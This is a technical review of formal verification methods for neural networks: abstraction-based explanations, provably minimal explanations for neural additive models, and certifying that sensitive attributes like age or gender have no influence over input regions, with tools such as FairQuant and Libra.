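*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the network by merging neurons that behave alike over the perturbation domain. It uses the construction from *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023), which computes a range for each neuron's output and groups neurons whose ranges all lie within a small tolerance of a common value. Many sigmoid neurons, for example, output almost exactly 0 or 1. Groups can also form around other values, because neurons that respond to neighbouring pixels in image networks often have similar values.

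The method then deletes the whole group. It multiplies each deleted neuron's range by its outgoing weights and adds the results to the next layer's constant terms, which become intervals. The abstract network therefore outputs a range for each score instead of a single number.

Take the three-input example network with inputs in [−1.3, 1.3], and delete its second ReLU unit. If x1 and x2 vary while x3 stays at 0, that unit receives x2 and outputs a value in [0, 1.3]. The abstract margin is

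ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1) + [−0.1, 1.2]

The true margin always lies in this range, because the interval contains the deleted unit's true output. The same argument works layer by layer in a deep network, because if the true outputs of one layer lie within the abstract outputs, so do the true outputs of the next layer. If the whole range of the abstract margin is positive at every point of the domain, the true margin is positive too. A free set of the abstract network is therefore also free in the original.

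An earlier method, *DeepAbstract* (2020), keeps one representative neuron from each group and adds the others' outgoing weights to its own. The smaller network only approximates the original, so a proof also needs a bound on the error. According to Ladner and Althoff, 80–90% of the neurons remain when such a bound is required.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar shortcut, which gives the merged neurons one common range and adds their weights. They warn that it is not sound in general. For instance, if two neurons have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, the shortcut cancels them even when their outputs differ.

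### Why minimality needs refinement

A set that is free in the abstract network is also free in the original, but an explanation that is minimal for the abstract network may not be minimal for the original. Suppose we run deletion on the abstract example network in the order x1, x2, x3, rebuilding the network for each query.

- With x1 free, the deleted unit always outputs 0 and the margin is at least 1.2, so x1 becomes free.
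- With x1 and x2 free, the abstract margin can be as low as −0.1, so x2 stays fixed.
- With x1 and x3 free, it can again be as low as −0.1, so x3 stays fixed.

The explanation is {x2, x3}. In the original network, the lowest margin is 0.25 when x1 and x2 vary together, so {x3} is enough.

Bassan and colleagues solve this by refining the abstract network. When a proof fails, their algorithm runs the original network on a counterexample from the abstract one. If the original network's decision changes, the input must stay fixed. If not, the algorithm restores some of the deleted neurons and tries again.

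In the example, the abstract margin reaches −0.1 at (−1.3, −1.3, 0), but the true margin there is 1.2. The algorithm therefore restores the deleted unit, which allows it to free x2. It then tests x3 and finds the point (−1.3, 0, −1.3), where the true margin is −0.1. So x3 stays fixed, and the result is {x3}.

In the experiments, the algorithm starts with 10% of the neurons and restores another 10% at each step until it has the whole network. Once a proof succeeds, it starts the next input at that percentage, since freeing more inputs makes the query harder.

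Bassan and colleagues prove that this gives the same minimal explanation as ordinary deletion in the same order, provided the verifier can settle every query on the full network. Their verifier, CORA, propagates sets forward through the network instead of using CROWN. Each set is a zonotope, which is a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1. Neurons can share these variables, so some terms cancel, as they do in linear bounds. At each activation function, CORA fits a line and adds an interval for the largest error, which encloses the function between two parallel lines.

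Set propagation alone is incomplete, so it can fail on the full network without finding a counterexample. The reported explanations are valid, but the theorem does not guarantee that they are minimal.

### How much time abstraction saves

The networks were much larger than the 20-unit ones used to test VeriX+. The MNIST network has several layers of 200 sigmoid units, and the convolutional part of the CIFAR-10 network outputs 32,768 values. The perturbations were small, with ε set to 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The table compares deletion on the original network with the abstraction method. The last two columns give explanation sizes in pixels when each run was limited to 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

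| Dataset | Full run, original (seconds) | Full run, abstraction | Size at the limit, original | Size at the limit, abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 | 122 | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 | 231 |

Abstraction cut the time by 36% to 56%. The difference in explanation sizes mostly reflects this speedup, because pixels that a run has not yet tested count as part of the explanation.

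On MNIST, refinement clearly helped, leaving 204 pixels at the time limit. Keeping 50% of the neurons throughout, the best fixed percentage that Bassan and colleagues tried, left 286. On CIFAR-10, refinement added almost nothing, leaving 308 pixels compared with 311 when keeping 90% of the neurons throughout.

The gain also depends on the activation function. On an MNIST network with ReLU units, abstraction reduced the explanation only from 440 pixels to 380 within a 20-second time limit. For a small text classifier with few nonlinear units, it cut the time from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

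Bassan and colleagues also report 36 seconds per explanation on the aircraft taxiing task, compared with 8,815 seconds for VeriX. But the two methods used different verifiers, and the paper gives no explanation size for VeriX, so this is weak evidence about abstraction itself. A more useful comparison is with Anchors and SIS, which search for sufficient sets of inputs by sampling. Their sets passed the sufficiency check for at most 25% of images on any of the three datasets, but Anchors took only about a second or less per image.

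Users can stop the algorithm early and still have a valid explanation. Bassan and colleagues also suggest that the level at which each pixel becomes free gives insight into the prediction. On one traffic sign, for example, the red circle was already free when the network was reduced to 10% of its neurons. But the level also depends on the traversal order, because inputs tested early are easier to free while fewer others vary.

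### Sums of one-input functions

A neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results. With two classes, the margin is

g(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n)

where b is a constant. Let d_i be the most that f_i can fall below its value at the original point v as input i varies. In a box, the inputs can all reach their worst values at once, so the lowest margin when a set F varies is exactly

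g(v) − (sum of d_i over all i in F)

FAME's certificate has the same form, but it subtracts from a baseline that the relaxation has already lowered, whereas the baseline here is the true margin.

Consider four inputs that start at 0 and range over [−1, 1], with b = 2.

| Input | Function | Lowest value | Largest fall, d_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.4·x1 | −1.4 at x1 = −1 | 1.4 |
| x2 | −0.5·ReLU(x2) | −0.5 at x2 = 1 | 0.5 |
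| x3 | 1.2·\|x3 − 0.5\| − 0.6 | −0.6 at x3 = 0.5 | 0.6 |
| x4 | −0.7·x4 | −0.7 at x4 = 1 | 0.7 |

Every function is 0 at the original point, so the margin is 2. If we free the inputs with the smallest falls first, x2, x3 and x4 use up 1.8 of it. The remaining 0.2 is smaller than x1's fall, so x1 must stay fixed and the explanation is {x1}. Deletion in numerical order would free x1 and x2, leaving 0.1, and return {x3, x4}. Both explanations are minimal, but only {x1} has the smallest possible size.

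Sorting works because replacing an input in a free set with one that has a smaller fall keeps the set free. So if the k inputs with the smallest falls cannot all vary together, no other set of k inputs can.

### Finding the order with a verifier

In practice each f_i is a neural network, so its lowest value is unknown. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) bound this value only tightly enough to sort the inputs. For each f_i they start with an interval that contains the lowest value, and use a verifier to check whether f_i always stays above the midpoint. If it does, the midpoint becomes the new lower end; otherwise it becomes the new upper end. They stop when the intervals for the falls no longer overlap. In the example, the falls for x3 and x4 differ by only 0.1. If their intervals start with a width of 2, six halvings narrow them to about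 0.03, which is enough to separate them.

A binary search then finds how many inputs can vary, starting from the smallest fall. These queries go to the whole model, because the intervals may be too wide to settle the question by addition. For 30 inputs this takes at most five queries, while ordinary deletion takes 30. (The printed pseudocode and proof for this step fix the inputs with the smallest falls instead of freeing them. The paper's slower version, which tests inputs one at a time, frees them as it should.)

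The logarithmic query count in the abstract omits most of the verifier calls used for sorting. Bassan and colleagues found that sorting often took three calls per input, so 30 inputs would need about 90. Those calls are on tiny one-input networks and can run in parallel.

Sorting takes longer when the falls are nearly equal. On a synthetic pair of functions, it took 0.08 seconds when their lowest values differed by 1 and 37 seconds when they differed by one ten-millionth.

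Finding a smallest explanation is still NP-hard for additive models, because a deep one-input network can compute the binary digits of its input and use them as truth values in a logical formula. But the problem doesn't require searching through exponentially many sets of inputs, as it can for general networks. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds that additive structure makes neural networks easier to explain only for certain explanation methods and input domains.

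### Results on medical and credit data

Bassan and colleagues used α,β-CROWN on three datasets with 20 to 30 inputs each. They compared their method with deleting inputs in the order the dataset lists them and in an order based on sensitivity, as in VeriX. They averaged the results over 50 decisions, with a time limit of 600 seconds.

| Dataset | Sorted: size | Seconds | Listed order: size | Seconds | Sensitivity order: size | Seconds |
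|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 36 | 16.6 | 635 | 16.3 | 637 |
| CREDIT | 3.8 | 133 | 12.4 | 474 | 3.8 | 408 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 | 318 | 15.6 | 146 | 9.5 | 250 |

On Breast Cancer, deletion took longer than the time limit on average, so its explanations probably include many inputs that deletion never tested. On CREDIT, sorting saved time compared with the sensitivity order but barely changed the size of the explanations. FICO HELOC gives the clearest evidence for smaller explanations, although the new method was slower there than deletion in either order.

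People usually interpret additive models by plotting each function at sampled points, which can miss a dip between them. In the four-input example, f_3 is at least 0 at −1, 0 and 1 but falls to −0.6 in between. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, explanations took only 5 to 7 seconds, but α,β-CROWN confirmed just 31% of them on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC. Missed dips may not be the main cause of the low rates, because when several inputs vary, a single sample also has to come near the worst value of every one.

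The guarantee of a smallest explanation does not always hold for decisions with three or more classes. For these, the paper suggests subtracting the highest rival score and then using the same algorithm. That difference is not additive, because the highest-scoring rival can change from point to point, so sorting can miss the largest free set, as FAME's greedy rule can. As an alternative, the paper suggests comparing against one chosen rival at a time, for which the guarantee does hold.

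### Where the bounds lose precision

An abstracted network loses precision in two ways. Each deleted neuron can take any value in its range, whatever the inputs are, so the abstraction allows combinations of values that the original network cannot produce. The verifier then adds relaxation error at the neurons that remain. Refinement removes the error from deleted neurons, but even the full network has relaxation error.

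In an additive model, the only looseness comes from the bounds on the one-input functions. Summing these bounds adds no further looseness, because no two functions share an input. The looseness is also easier to reduce, because each function has only one input range to split.

### What an additive model gives up

Abstraction explains a network that already exists, whereas the additive method requires developers to use a restricted kind of model. An additive model cannot represent interactions between inputs. For any additive margin of two inputs,

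g(0, 0) + g(1, 1) = g(0, 1) + g(1, 0)

So no additive model can accept an applicant when two yes-or-no answers agree and reject one when they differ, because the left side would then be positive and the right side negative.

The accuracy lost by making a model additive depends on the data. The additive models that Bassan and colleagues explained were 97.4% accurate on Breast Cancer, 94.9% on CREDIT and 69.0% on FICO HELOC, but the paper gives no figures for unrestricted networks on the same data. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026) say in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* that additive architectures often fall short in predictive power. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026) note in *Neural Additive Experts* that allowing interactions between inputs can raise accuracy but may obscure what each input contributes. With interactions, the output would also no longer be an exact sum of separate contributions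 from each input, which the smallest-explanation proof requires.

Even in an additive model, an input that has to stay fixed may carry no information about the outcome on its own. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that such models can give importance to "suppressor" variables. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so its decision can depend on the second reading, even though that reading alone contains no information about the signal.

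## Sensitive attributes: proving that an input has no influence over a whole region

Each certificate so far covers a single decision. A lender may need to prove the stronger claim from the first section, that an input such as age has no influence anywhere in a region of possible applicants.

Write a for the attribute, r for all the other inputs and g for the margin in favour of approval. The attribute has no influence over a region if the region contains no r, a and a′ for which

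g(r, a) > 0 and g(r, a′) ≤ 0

A counterexample to the claim that a sensitive attribute has no influence is a pair of applicants who differ only in that attribute and receive different decisions. Verification researchers call the claim a hyperproperty because checking it takes two runs of the network. Fairness researchers call it causal, dependency or individual fairness, with small differences in definition.

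An ordinary robustness query cannot prove that a sensitive attribute has no influence over a whole region, however large its perturbation domain. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) points out that a robustness verifier given the whole region would try to prove that everyone receives the same decision, which is false for any useful classifier. Checking known individuals one by one isn't enough either. In one test on census data, *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) found no violations near any training example, but could certify only 66% of the parts it had divided the input region into.

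### Bounding the difference between two runs

Bounding the two runs separately ignores that they share every input except the attribute, just as interval arithmetic ignores that the two terms in x − x are equal. If a network's score is x1, a shared input in [−1, 1], separate bounds show only that the runs differ by at most 2, while bounding the difference directly gives 0.

Kim and colleagues give a small hiring network that shows the effect with ReLU units. Its inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, gender a (0 for female, 1 for male) and years of experience e from 0 to 5. It makes an offer if this score is positive:

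0.2·ReLU(2·s + 0.5·a + 1.2·e) − ReLU(−0.2·s + 0.7·a + 0.4·e)

The table gives bounds on how much the score changes when only an applicant's gender changes, from female to male. The bounds treat s and e as continuous.

| Method | Lowest change | Highest change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds for each run | −3.44 | 2.57 |
| Both runs in one computation graph, bounded with CROWN | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| Difference tracked through each unit | −0.6 | 0.1 |
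| True range | −0.6 | 0.1 |

Tighter separate bounds would barely help. Even the exact range of scores for each gender leaves a possible change of −3.40 to 2.48.

The second method puts both runs in one graph, where the two copies of the network read s and e from the same nodes. Backward substitution then adds up the contributions of s from both copies, and most of them cancel. The first ReLU unit is always active, so it contributes exactly 0.2·0.5 = 0.1. The remaining error comes from the second unit, which CROWN relaxes independently in each run. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) reduces this kind of error by optimising the linear bounds of all the runs jointly.

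The third method propagates the difference between the two runs. Constant terms and inputs that are equal in both runs cancel. The value entering the second unit is therefore always 0.7 higher in the male run, which raises the unit's output by between 0 and 0.7. The score changes by at least 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 and at most 0.1.

In deeper layers, the difference Δ entering a unit may be positive or negative. If it lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the difference between the two ReLU outputs lies between these lines:

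l·(u − Δ)/(u − l) and u·(Δ − l)/(u − l)

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightens this relaxation by splitting on the sign of Δ. After a split, the output difference lies between 0 and Δ. This bound is still not exact, so the method remains incomplete. On 817 problems where every input can change slightly, it solved more than splitting individual neurons did. The same rules apply to a single attribute if the differences in all other inputs start at zero.

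Another option is to bound the derivative of the score with respect to the attribute. In the hiring network, this derivative is 0.1 when the second unit is inactive and −0.6 when that unit is active. Since a moves from 0 to 1, the change in the score is again between −0.6 and 0.1.

A nonzero difference changes a decision only if the score is close enough to zero. A woman who scores above 0.6 would still get an offer as a man, and one who scores −0.1 or less would still be rejected. With whole-number values of s and e, there are 30 female–male pairs. In 24 of them, both people get the same decision, and these two rules certify 23 of those 24. The exception is s = 1 and e = 4, where the woman scores −0.04, which is too close to zero for the bound to rule out an offer to the man.

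### FairQuant: splitting the region

FairQuant bounds the network's output separately for each gender, but it compares only the signs of the bounds. If both output ranges are positive or both are negative, gender has no influence on the decision in that part of the region. If one is positive and the other negative, gender changes everyone's decision there. Otherwise, FairQuant halves the range of another input and tries again. It chooses the input with the largest product of range and derivative bound.

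In the hiring network, the first split separates interview scores of 4 and 5 from the rest. For scores of 4 and 5, the network's output is between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs. The next split certifies the six pairs with an interview score of 3, bringing the certified share to 60%.

Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with an earlier certifier, Biswas and Rajan's *Fairify* (2022). Fairify divides the region into fixed boxes in advance. For each box, it uses interval bounds to remove neurons that are always inactive, then gives two copies of the remaining network to a solver for logical constraints. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) uses a similar two-copy encoding with a mixed-integer solver.

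Each tool had 30 minutes per network. The ranges in the table cover all the networks for each dataset.

| Dataset | Attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0.4–71 s |
| German credit | age | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult income | gender | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 0.9 s–8 min |
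| Compas reoffending | race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 0.01–101 s |

FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, so the attribute influenced some decisions in every one of them.

Fairify's certified shares are low partly because the comparison counts a whole box as uncertified if it contains one counterexample, and Fairify's boxes are large. On one German credit network, Fairify settled 200 of 201 boxes, but 194 of those contained a counterexample, so its certified share was 3%. FairQuant certified 58% of the same region by using smaller boxes.

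These percentages measure the volume of the input region, not the proportion of real applicants. The German credit data describe 1,000 people, while the region contains over 435 trillion possible applicants. Kim and colleagues note that the calculation could instead weight each part of the region by how common such applicants are.

An undecided part of the region is not necessarily biased. For example, a score could be the sum of ten inputs, each in [−1, 1], and ignore the attribute. FairQuant stops after at most 20 halvings, or two per input, and the boundary between approval and rejection then still passes through 79% of the boxes. Both groups' ranges include zero in those boxes, so FairQuant would leave 79% of the region undecided. Tracking the difference would certify the whole region at once. This may be one reason FairQuant left some of the region undecided on the datasets with 13 to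 20 inputs, but none on Compas, which has six.

Kim and colleagues also tried α,β-CROWN on a merged network containing two copies of the original. It found counterexamples within seconds, but a query ends at the first counterexample and doesn't certify any share of the region. Running α,β-CROWN separately on parts of the region would give a certified share.

### Libra: exact analysis of small networks

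*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents Libra, a tool that can certify regions containing a decision boundary. Libra works backwards from each decision to find all the inputs that lead to it, then drops the sensitive attribute from the description of those inputs. If the resulting sets for approval and denial overlap, the attribute affects the decision there.

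Suppose a network denies loans above €10,000 to people over 60 and approves all others. Ignoring age, the denied set is amounts above €10,000 and the approved set is any amount. They overlap above €10,000, which is where age matters. If the network instead denied every loan above €10,000, the sets would not overlap, and Libra would certify the whole region.

The backward analysis is exact for ReLU networks, but the number of cases can double with each unit whose state is unknown. Libra therefore first divides the region into boxes, using interval or linear bounds to find units that are always active or always inactive. It never splits along the sensitive attribute, such as age, because young and old people would then be in different boxes and Libra would not compare them. If a box has only one possible decision, Libra certifies it immediately. If too many units remain undetermined, Libra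 splits the box again, or leaves it out if it is below a minimum size.

In Urban and colleagues' example, a network with four hidden units decides on loans from the amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to [0, 1]. Libra splits the amount at 0.5 and 0.75. It certifies that age has no influence when the amount is below 0.5, and finds that age matters for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, which make up 21% of the region. Above 0.75, too many units are still undetermined for Libra to reach a conclusion.

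The share of the region Libra can analyse depends heavily on the bounds used in the first step. On an Adult network with 40 hidden units, it could analyse at most 0.8% with intervals, 31% with DeepPoly's linear bounds and 37% with another symbolic method, which took 11.5 hours. (These shares include any areas where Libra found bias.) Smaller regions are easier to analyse. For single, white, blue-collar workers in the private sector aged 53 or under, Libra used linear bounds to certify 99.9% of the region in seven minutes on a network with 1,280 hidden units. Analysing the same network over the full region exceeded the 13-hour limit.

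Urban and colleagues also tested whether Libra can detect bias they had added to the training data. For comparison, they first made an unbiased version of the German credit data by taking the largest group and copying each person once for every other value of the age attribute, so that age had no effect on any outcome. In networks trained on this data, age still changed decisions in a median of about 7% of the region for loans above €1,000. When they added bias against older applicants who asked for such loans, the median rose to 23%.

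### Training and repairing networks for certification

Khedr and Shoukry train networks to be easier to certify. They join two copies of a network, use linear relaxation to compute an upper bound on the difference between the two scores, and add that bound to the training loss. But the bound covers every pair of people in the region, including pairs who differ in many inputs, so it can be zero only if the network gives everyone the same score. Their theorem that a zero bound guarantees fairness therefore applies only to constant networks. If the two copies shared every input except the sensitive attribute, the added term would penalise only that attribute's effect.

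The penalty still helped in practice. A separate complete verifier checked the trained networks, most of which had two layers of 20 neurons. It checked the region in parts, one for each combination of categories. On Adult, the penalty raised the share of parts certified from 2% to 98%, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.3%. On data about law students, the share rose from 34% to 70%, but a penalty based on bounds around individual training examples raised it to 86%. These shares count every part equally, so they are not comparable with FairQuant's.

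*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from networks that Fairify has certified over the entire input space, and reports a formal proof for the trained networks too. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs existing networks. It uses auto_LiRPA to bound the last hidden layer's values for everyone similar to a chosen individual, and adjusts the earlier layers to tighten those bounds. A solver then changes the final layer so that all these people provably receive the same decision. The proof covers only the chosen individuals and those similar to them. The paper also reports a 93% improvement in fairness across the entire input space, but this figure is measured rather than guaranteed.

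### A standard way to write two-run queries

Until recently, the standard format for verification queries, VNN-LIB, could describe only one run of one network. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, hyperproperties, which relate several runs, needed special tools. Users worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one model file. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), merging prevents solvers from sharing bounds between the copies, and the file they verify is no longer the one people deploy.

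VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several network declarations in one query and lets users mark one network as equal to another. A fairness query can declare a network twice and require that all inputs except the attribute match and that one score be positive and the other negative. If the solver proves that no such pair of inputs exists, the attribute has no influence in the region.

Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a version in the new format. Tools could handle most of these benchmarks and used the old format for features they did not recognize. The new format contains the information solvers need to track differences between runs, but solvers still have to implement that tracking.

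### When other inputs stand in for the attribute

The easiest way to prove that a network ignores age is to leave age out of its inputs, but other inputs may carry much the same information. Urban and colleagues note, for example, that a postal code can stand in for race and a first name for gender.

Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another live in a certain district, and a lender's network approves exactly the applicants who live there. Changing an applicant's group while keeping the address fixed never alters the decision, so the network passes the test even though it approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

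Certifiers can address this by treating the proxy as sensitive too. Libra accepts any set of inputs as sensitive, so a user can let group and district vary together, and this network would then fail. But the user has to know which inputs are proxies, and the network can no longer use any input added to the set. If every input counts as sensitive, only a network that gives everyone the same decision can pass.

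It can also be unclear whether an input is a proxy or a legitimate reason for a decision. Urban and colleagues trained networks on reoffending data that they had balanced by race. For white defendants, the number of prior offences changed the predicted risk in a median of 18% of the region. They regard this influence as intended. Libra can locate such an influence, but people must decide whether it is acceptable.

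Biswas and Rajan also offer a stricter test, as do Khedr and Shoukry, in which the other inputs can differ slightly along with the attribute. For example, two applicants might count as similar if their ages are within five years. Over a whole region, this test is much stricter than it seems, because if people aged 30 and 35 must receive the same decision, and so must people aged 35 and 40, then eventually people of every age must. The same is true of income or any other number that can change in small enough steps.

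Khedr and Shoukry certified 100% of the parts for an Adult network under this stricter test. That network must ignore all its numerical inputs, including age and hours worked, unless some of them change only in steps larger than the tolerance. Its accuracy was 82.3%, about two percentage points below the ordinary network's.

Group fairness compares outcomes such as approval rates between groups, so measuring it would directly reveal the lender's district rule. But that requires knowing how common different kinds of applicants are, which bounds over a region do not provide. Khedr and Shoukry leave the effect of their training method on group fairness as an open question.
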